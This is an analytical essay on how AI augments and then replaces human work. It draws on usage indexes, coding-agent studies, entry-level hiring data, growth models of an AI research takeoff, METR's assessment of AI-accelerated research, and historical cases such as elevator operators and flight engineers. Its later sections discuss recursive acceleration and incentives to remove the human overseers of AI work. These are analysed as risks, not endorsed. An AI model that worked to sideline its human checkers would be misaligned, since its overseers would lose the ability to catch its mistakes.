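Few firms publish comparisons of their staff with AI working alone. However, AI companies have records of how customers divide work with their models, and Anthropic has published summaries of its records since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported the index's finding that people used Claude, Anthropic's model, more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper.

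For the Index, Anthropic uses a language model to sort a large sample of anonymized conversations by type. Two types count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and takes the result with little discussion. In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and then asks for corrections, such as a more casual version of an email. Conversations count as augmentation when the user learns about a subject, asks for comments on their own work, or develops something jointly with Claude (which Anthropic calls "task iteration").

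Feedback loops differ only slightly from task iteration, but how they are classified determines whether augmentation or automation is more common in the Index data. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts feedback loops as augmentation, and finds that 78.7 percent of 3,364 interaction patterns are augmentation. Feedback loops account for 32.5 percentage points of that figure. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would make the same data 46.2 percent augmentation and 53.8 percent automation.

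The labels "augmented" and "automated" don't show whether anyone lost a job. If a lawyer asks Claude to check a contract she has drafted, the conversation counts as augmented, even if a paralegal used to do the checking. A manager's request to translate one paragraph of a report counts as automated, even if no translator ever worked on those reports. The labels also don't cover what happens after the conversation, when the user may rewrite the result or throw it away. And only 46 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, were for work in November 2025. The rest were personal or for coursework.

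The labels seem to reflect a real difference between activities, since people tend to use Claude in more automated ways for those that *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates as exposed only to substitution. The paper presents this as secondary evidence.

### A series that changed direction

The table lists the results in order. The last column covers companies whose software sends requests to Claude through a programming interface, usually without a person typing them.

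| Date of the conversations | Chat on Claude.ai | Business use through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 57% augmented, 43% automated | Not yet in the Index |
| August 2025 | 47% augmented, 49% automated | 77% automated |
| November 2025 | 52% augmented, 45% automated | About 75% automated |
| February 2026 | Slightly more augmented than in November | Much less automated than in November |

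The 57 percent comes from Empirical Economics of AI's *Anthropic Economic Index Report*, a summary of the early research. Anthropic's later reports give 56 and 41 percent for the same period and leave the remaining conversations unclassified. In September 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) reported that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Three months later it had fallen to 32 percent, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that the August figures had overstated how quickly automation was growing.

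Automation's share has both risen and fallen, but these turns may be artifacts of changes in how Anthropic classified conversations. Anthropic used a newer model to classify the August conversations. When Appel and colleagues reclassified them with the older model, automation came to 45 percent instead of 49. By that count, augmentation was still ahead unless about a tenth of conversations fitted neither label. Anthropic changed the classifier again for November, when automation fell by four points, the same as the gap between the two earlier classifiers on the August conversations. The rise in directive use is more likely to be real, since it appeared with both classifiers and across many occupations.

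Anthropic attributes part of the November reversal to new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, which may have encouraged people to work on a document in several rounds. The timing fits, but no one has tested whether the people who used those features were the ones who delegated less.

A change in who uses Claude is a weaker explanation. According to Anthropic (2026), people who signed up at least six months earlier are more likely to iterate and much less likely to give directive instructions than newer users. The wave of casual users who arrived around February 2026 should therefore have pushed automation up, yet augmentation rose slightly. The same finding weakens the September report's idea that people delegate more as they gain experience, although long-standing users are not a random group, since many were programmers from the start and those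 who found Claude useless have left. The cause of any growth in delegation matters, according to Appel and colleagues, because the workers who adapt best should gain if users are learning, whereas the workers who did the delegated tasks are more likely to lose them if models are improving.

Delegation can also grow outside the chat service, where the main series doesn't measure it. Suppose people hold 100 chats a day, of which 52 are augmented and 48 delegated. A year later the chat figures are the same, but people also start 100 sessions a day with an autonomous agent and delegate the whole task in 90 of them. The delegated share of all use has risen from 48 to 69 percent.

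Something like this has been happening with programming, which has been moving from Claude.ai to the coding agent Claude Code. This shift may explain part of the fall in automated business use. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and Anthropic samples business traffic as single requests with their replies. The classifier can therefore label parts of one long delegated job separately, and some of those parts may look like collaboration.

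In June 2026 Anthropic changed its sampling because so much use now came from long agent sessions. The main findings of its June report do not include a new overall split, and in mid-November Anthropic's Index page still listed June 26 as its last update. The report does compare the same kinds of work on different products. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the user leaves to the AI's judgment, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher than chats. About two thirds of that difference comes from people leaving more to the AI on the same tasks, and a gap of 0.26 points remains when both products run on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. How much people delegate therefore depends partly on the product, even when the model is no more capable.

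### Software, where delegation has gone furthest

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code, became generally available in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It suggested a line or a function that the programmer could accept, and ChatGPT added conversation. Quispe and Xu distinguish these tools from agents by who carries out the task. With the earlier tools, the programmer reads the suggestion, puts it in the right place and runs it. An agent opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, while the programmer specifies the job and checks the result.

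In late 2023 the best model could fix 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real faults reported in software projects. By May 2025 the best score was above 70 percent, though people had removed unsuitable problems from that version of the test. Agents became available to ordinary customers between November 2024 and May 2025. AI could therefore suggest code but not deliver it for about three years after Copilot's release.

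Quispe and Xu's GitHub study, whose main result supports the complement view, also shows how programmers use agents. Claude Code normally adds a co-author line to the changes it makes, so Quispe and Xu could date each developer's first visible use of it. They sorted 57 million changed files by programming language and compared developers who had just started using it with those who would start later. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer used for the first time rose by 1.2, roughly four times the usual monthly number. Developers who had worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience.

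These developers had not learned the new languages. A Python programmer who uses an agent to write a program in Rust may still be unable to write Rust herself. The agent has augmented her, but it has also done work that might otherwise have gone to a Rust programmer, much as page-layout software helped designers but took work away from typesetters.

People still decide most of what the agents work on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and people used more sessions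 to run software, analyze data and write documents.

Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at an intermediate level or above. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. The analysis leaves out sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, which make up a substantial share of the total and presumably involve the most delegation. It therefore describes how people share work with an agent when they are present, but overstates how often people are present.

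Anthropic's own staff have gone further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees ran directly were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the report assumes each employee works 40 hours a week, so the ratio implies 240 agent hours per employee per week. A week has only 168 hours, so employees must be running more than one agent at a time. The ratio reflects how many agents are running and doesn't measure what share of the work they do.

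*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a more telling figure from the same report. Agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting for a person, so the same sessions would take a fifth of the time if people answered instantly. Because people are the bottleneck, their decisions are valuable, and the company has a strong reason to need fewer of those decisions. Employees already devote 22 percent of their sessions to managing agents rather than to the work itself, up from 10 percent.

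Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted agents. According to the Korean summary, this analysis compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and code written by agents was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed later. Adoption was not random, so the most productive engineers may have started first. Anthropic also sells the product, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the report, which came shortly before a possible stock-market listing.

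### Who gains and who is not hired

Early studies of AI at work found the largest gains among beginners. Quispe and Xu cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff. An AI assistant raised their productivity by about 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices. Higher output per person can mean fewer jobs, as in the claims office, so these gains may not help people starting a career. If the number of calls stays the same, 75 novices can do the work of 100, a larger reduction than for more experienced staff.

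In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such losses in the United States. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in the most and least exposed groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group fell by about 14 percent (15 log points) relative to the least exposed. Estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant. The effect showed up in employment more than in pay.

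The comparison controls for anything that affects all of a firm's workers at once. If high interest rates made a software company cut staff across the board, that would not count as an effect of AI. But the comparison can't rule out that companies hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then cut back on juniors in particular.

They also used Anthropic's labels to separate occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which people mostly use it to augment their work, and found that the losses among young workers were concentrated in the first group. Changes to the classifier make the Index hard to compare over time, but they matter less here because the comparison is between occupations. This is the best evidence that delegation, rather than AI use in general, is associated with fewer entry-level jobs. But the labels still describe conversations,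 and occupations with many automated conversations may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Older workers kept their jobs, but this does not by itself show that AI augments them. Workers are in the 22-to-25 group for only four years, so a firm that stops hiring people of that age will have none left after four years, even if it dismisses nobody. Suppose everyone joins at 22 and stays, and firms cut hiring by a fifth. After three years, three of the group's four yearly intakes will be a fifth smaller, so the group will have shrunk by 15 percent, while the number of older workers will not have changed. Any technology or recession that makes firms hire less, without dismissing people, would reduce employment first among the young.

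Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found a similar but weaker pattern in March 2026. According to TechInformed, unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but there were tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. State of AI puts the slowdown at 14 percent, with no similar effect among workers over 25, and quotes the paper's description of it as "barely statistically significant". The paper partly supports *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, but its result is too close to the threshold for statistical significance to be a strong replication.

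Entry-level jobs could be disappearing even though unemployment has not risen. A graduate who cannot find a programming job may take a different one or stay in education, and neither counts as unemployment. When AT&T's companies converted a city to dial telephones, the young women who would have become operators mostly found other work too.

National figures for late 2026 also suggest that the weakness is in hiring rather than in dismissals. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 percent, with hiring stalled. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026, according to Fortune, McCrory argued that AI had not materially raised unemployment. He was right about the figures so far, but most of Amodei's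 five-year period remained.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month nationwide, and companies may blame AI for some cuts to avoid admitting less flattering causes. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict and name AI as a possible cause. Most of the gap comes from people firms never hired rather than people they dismissed. The estimate depends on how long the earlier trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe. But white-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

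Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in late November 2026, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. The companies are all Anthropic customers, so they can't represent firms in general.

### Two stages at the same time

At Anthropic, experienced staff seem to be gaining from AI while entry-level jobs become scarcer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and about a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports an interview in which co-founder Jack Clark said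 the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Claude now does much of the work of running experiments, for which senior researchers once needed large teams.

The junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of juniors may still have risen. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff grew as fast, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 technical employees at the start. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* confirms that the number of technical jobs was still growing. In a company that was not growing, the same change in hiring would have left fewer juniors each year.

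This complicates the idea of two successive stages more than it refutes it. An agent that carries out a senior engineer's plan helps that engineer while doing work a junior engineer used to do. Augmentation and substitution can therefore happen in the same office in the same month, and the economy has no date on which augmentation ends and substitution begins. Both also happened at once in London's taxi trade, although there the newcomers gained and the experts lost, whereas coding agents seem to help experts and hurt newcomers.

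Augmentation could still come before substitution within each group of workers, but end sooner for beginners. Quispe and Xu describe a theory by Ide and Talamàs that predicts this. Under the theory, AI that only assists would benefit the least knowledgeable workers most, while autonomous AI would benefit the most knowledgeable. Support staff using an assistant fit the first half of the prediction, and Anthropic's engineers fit the second. Wallstreetcn reports that an administrative assistant at Anthropic said the team was already past using Claude to augment entry-level administrative work.

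The dates fit less well, because agents became widely available only between late 2024 and mid-2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published their results in November 2025, so most of the decline they measured happened while AI could mainly chat and complete text. Either assistants were already reducing the demand for beginners, which would be consistent with the support center figures, or part of the decline had another cause. A cleaner test would be to check whether the gap between young and older workers in exposed occupations widened faster after agents spread.

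It is also unclear whether experienced workers are in a longer version of the same sequence. Their current advantage is in planning and judging results. In the June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only a tenth thought they were likely to lose their own job. They were more worried about junior colleagues, and over a third saw a greater than 60 percent chance that a junior colleague would lose a job within the year. The respondents were frequent users, and nearly a third had computing or mathematical jobs. People also tend to be more optimistic about themselves than about others.

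A person who never gets a first job never experiences the augmentation period, however long it lasts for those already employed. The period may also be harder to extend later, because today's juniors would have become the kind of experienced staff that agents now help and that firms rely on to check the agents' work.

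## What the order implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Engineers at AI companies already hand much of their work to agents, but a large productivity gain for each engineer does not by itself produce a takeoff. As long as an essential part of AI research needs people, that part limits how fast the research can progress.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days, while people still need 10 days for the rest. The project takes 19 days, so research goes 100/19, or about 5.3, times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *v* times as fast as people did, the speed-up is

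1/[(1 − *s*) + *s*/*v*]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up for the whole project.

| Speed of AI compared with people | AI does 50% | AI does 90% | AI does 99% | AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When people still do half the work, research moves at about the same speed whether the AI is ten times as fast as they are or a thousand times. Handing the last tenth of the work to the AI, however, less than doubles the speed of research with the slowest AI in the table and multiplies it by about a hundred with the fastest.

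AI's effect on research can look like mild augmentation until late and then jump. Suppose an AI that works 100 times as fast as people takes over another tenth of researchers' original work every six months. After four years, researchers are nearly five times as productive as at the start, and no project can finish without them. Research goes nine times as fast as at the start after four and a half years, and a hundred times as fast after five.

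The formula assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Real researchers can adjust, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about a few. According to the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If coding had taken half of their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they could at most have doubled their output of useful code. Either the bottleneck is looser than the formula assumes, or much of the extra code is worth little. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that the figure implies individual researchers work more than twice as fast, though some of his colleagues disagree.

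### What growth models assume about the remaining human work

Hanson's growth model has no such ceiling. In it, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, so world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The workforce grows only as fast as the population, at 1.5 percent a year, until machines can do human jobs. Investors can then add to it by buying computers.

Hanson also works out what happens if some jobs stay exclusively human. If labor's share of output falls from 25 percent to 5 percent instead of to zero, the economy doubles every 27 months, or grows about 31 percent a year. Keeping those jobs human slows this takeoff by about a third but does not prevent it.

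The disagreement with the 19-day project is about how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the project, this elasticity is zero, since no amount of AI work replaces the ten days of human work. Hanson sets it at one, so extra machine work always raises output, even if human work stays fixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, puts it between zero and one. Production then has "weak links", and growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

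Their production function gives a ceiling for this case too. If people still do a share *h* of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is σ, then even with unlimited machines output can rise to at most

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its level before automation.

| Tasks that people still do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 | Ceiling with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4 | None |
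| A tenth | 10 | 100 | None |
| A hundredth | 100 | 10,000 | None |

Someone who expects the last human tasks to restrain a takeoff therefore has to say how low this elasticity is. If it is one half and people still do a tenth of tasks, the ceiling on output is so high that it would hardly restrain growth at ordinary rates for decades.

Aghion, Jones, and Jones use weak links to explain why growth did not accelerate during 150 years of automation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output can grow steadily. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend only a limited share of their income on them, and labor still earns about two thirds of all income even as its share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Weak links can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. But the economy in this example approaches full automation without ever reaching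 it, so the example cannot show what happens when machines take over the last task.

A takeoff could also start early. In one variation of Hanson's model, technology improves with experience in production, so growth leads to faster growth. When machines take over just under one percentage point of labor's 25% share of output, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more automation, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. Hanson prefers the more cautious version, but this one is a reason not to assume that only the last tasks to be automated matter.

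In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) values human work by the computing power, or compute, that a machine would need to do it. He assumes that machines with enough compute can eventually do any job. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, whereas hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

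Restrepo argues that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, whatever the initial elasticity of substitution. People may help with this work, but their labor then only adds to what computers produce and is worth the compute it saves. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but this does not slow growth. If he is right, the survival of many human jobs would not be a sign that a takeoff was far away.

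When AI also does the science, output in this model grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent a year. Growth doesn't explode, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. AI that designed better chips or built data centers faster would undermine that assumption.

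In Restrepo's model, scarce compute could also replace the late jump with a gradual rise, because firms would automate each task gradually, as it became worth the expense. If compute is plentiful and only the method is missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds a method. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which would make all computers together equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need far less compute than a brain for many tasks, so compute may be less scarce than these figures imply.

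### Why earlier machines spread slowly, and whether AI will

None of these calculations allows for the time it takes to put machines to use. Hanson explicitly assumes that people can produce and use any kind of capital instantly. But tractors took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses on American farms, and AT&T needed decades to install a switch that already worked. The table compares the main causes of such delays with AI's situation.

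| Cause of delay | In earlier cases | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in early machines | Automatic switches took until the late 1910s to match operators | Models improve every year, often within months |
| Reorganizing firms | AT&T had to change its billing, directories and telephone numbers | Agents can use a firm's existing software and may plan the reorganization, but managers still have to agree to it |
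| Scale | Dial exchanges paid mainly in large cities | A small firm can rent the same model as a large one |
| Equipment | Factories had to build each loom and tractor | Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity |
| Training | Callers had to learn to dial, and AT&T had to find people to maintain the machines | Every copy has the same skills, and users can give instructions in ordinary language |

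Most of these comparisons point to faster adoption, as do sales figures. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This growth shows that customers are buying AI quickly, but not that they have reorganized around it, which Anthropic's customers said the most valuable uses often required.

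Training a new model also takes time, and a better training method has no effect until a company has trained a model with it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this delay to its model of AI progress and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The old delays matter more outside software. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design on computers and another eight for trials and approval. AI that designed drugs instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight. Much of what Restrepo counts as probable bottleneck work is also physical, including growing food, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. AI could control the machines for this work, but someone would first have to build them.

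A takeoff across the whole economy would require a great deal of building. In Hanson's model, capital other than computers grows in step with output, so the number of factories, roads and power stations would have to double every 18 months. An economy that needs five years to plan and build a power station could not do that, however good its software. AI might shorten the five years, but mostly through robots and construction equipment that also take time to make.

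AI research involves unusually little physical work. Researchers mainly write code, run experiments on computers and read the results, and their employers can use a new model before anyone else. Progress in AI could therefore speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changed slowly, though it would still depend on that economy for chips and electricity.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

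Estimates of how much AI sped up programmers differed widely in the first half of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, compares several of them. A METR study published in February found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at four times on average.

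METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of this kind, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted the difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers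 tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, works backward from the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

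Models improve because companies use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that labor has to speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

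When tasks come in fixed proportions, the bottleneck formula allows a tenfold speed-up only if AI has taken over at least 90 percent of the work researchers originally did. AI may have done so, researchers may have found ways to need less of the slow human work, or the tenfold estimate may be too high. Cotra does not suggest that Anthropic has replaced its researchers, but compares them to people in a time warp who live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

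Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. His estimate allows for the fact that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Part of the growth in experiment compute may still be an indirect effect of AI, since faster researchers can use more of it.

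A pseudonymous blogger offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train models to reason at length. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps for the same reason. This would explain why the estimate falls when the analysis includes other companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a general acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none.

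OpenAI's figures show a sharper change than Anthropic's. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from 13 models that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

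This curve does not show how much of the work people did. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and quickly caught up by applying two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a steep fall without any help from AI, and the fall would slow once the backlog was gone. More months of data should help distinguish a backlog from a lasting change.

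Pretraining loss also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026). A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore not a sevenfold change in how fast AI becomes more useful.

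### Which research tasks might stay human longest

Judgment is a likely candidate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests of tasks that matter for AI research (results summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. But METR's staff found none of the models' new AI evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

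Choices of research direction, like the software work that Erdil and colleagues described, are hard to grade. It may take months to learn whether a choice was right. AI could therefore take over nearly all the coding and experiments while people keep deciding what to try, much as Claude Code's users still make most of the planning decisions. How long this lasts depends partly on whether AI's judgment improves along with its other skills, and partly on whether good judgment stays essential. It might not, because if experiments cost very little, a company could try many directions and keep the ones that worked.

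Forecasters have moved their dates quickly. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August his median was November 2027, though Lifland's was still January 2030. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

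An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. A company could reach both milestones and still get better results from people and AI together than from AI alone, so the augmentation period might continue past the forecast date.

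The forecasts based on programmers' speed-up show how late the change could become obvious. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up was two, that the gain above one doubled every five months, and that the threshold for the Automated Coder was a speed-up of 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. After 15 months the speed-up would be nine, less than halfway to the threshold, with about six months to go.

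The forecasters did not expect the latest acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Some of the new forecasts may be overreactions to a single assessment with wide error bars and redacted evidence. But the forecasting errors in 2026 were mostly underestimates, even among people who study the subject full time.

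Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more moderate conclusion from the same evidence. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. It would do so only if better AI supplied more research labor, the extra labor produced more research, and that research improved AI enough to repeat the cycle. A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in the growth of compute is evidence against the strictest bottleneck models, in which more labor would have achieved little. Compute could still limit progress later.

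Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without a self-reinforcing cycle. That is far below the hundredfold jump in the table of speed-ups, because experiments would still take computer time. If a 100-day project includes ten days of computing that nobody can shorten, it would still take at least ten days with all the human work automated.

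## What the order implies for people in oversight roles

A company that wants research to go ten times as fast has a reason to remove everyone the machines have to wait for, including the people who check the machines' work. In earlier cases, people often kept such jobs long after a machine could run without them, but keeping the job did not guarantee they could still catch its mistakes.

### Elevators, cockpits and robotaxis

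Bessen found only one occupation that had disappeared mainly because of automation, that of elevator operator, and its jobs disappeared slowly. An operator worked a lever to control the car's speed, stopped it level with each floor and opened the doors. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) dates the first driverless elevator to 1900 and says people walked in, saw no operator and walked out. But The Health Care Blog quotes an elevator engineer who puts the first one in 1950, in an office building in Dallas.

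The dates probably refer to different machines. Early push-button elevators answered one call at a time, which was good enough for a small apartment house but not for an office tower during the morning rush. Operators therefore stayed in busy buildings partly because the elevators couldn't handle the traffic without them. They also stayed because they made passengers feel safe, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*.

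A strike by New York's elevator operators in September 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, WLRN (2015) reports. Passengers had often watched operators move the levers but would not touch the controls themselves. On the fifth day the strikers and the building owners agreed to arbitration, according to Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The strike showed how much the city depended on its operators, which gave building owners a good reason to replace them. Automatic elevators that could handle office crowds arrived about five years later, so it is hard to say how much the strike contributed to the operators' replacement. Their union counted 35,000 operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963.

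In the 1950s a long-distance airliner could carry a cockpit crew of two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who watched the engines and the fuel. Better equipment made the navigator and the radio operator unnecessary. By about 1980 computers could do most of the flight engineer's monitoring too, though the American pilots' union still wanted a third person on new jets. A presidential task force decided in 1981 that two pilots were enough, and manufacturers designed later airliners without an engineer's seat. Flight engineers went on working in older aircraft for decades, much as telephone operators did in towns that did not yet have dial telephones.

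The second pilot has lasted longer. Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline flight, but American and European rules still require two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping both pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or asleep unnoticed, and a pilot who has just woken needs time to become fully alert. Pilots' unions, which want to keep the jobs, had campaigned against the change, but the study's reasons hold regardless of the unions' interests.

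The flight engineer was a backup for the aircraft's systems, so the job became less necessary as those systems became more reliable. The second pilot is still needed because the job also includes backing up the first pilot, who has not become more reliable. A better autopilot removes the need for that backup only when it can fly and land the aircraft with nobody fit to help. The two-pilot rule also requires those who want smaller crews to prove that they are safe, and emergencies are so rare that ordinary flights provide very little evidence.

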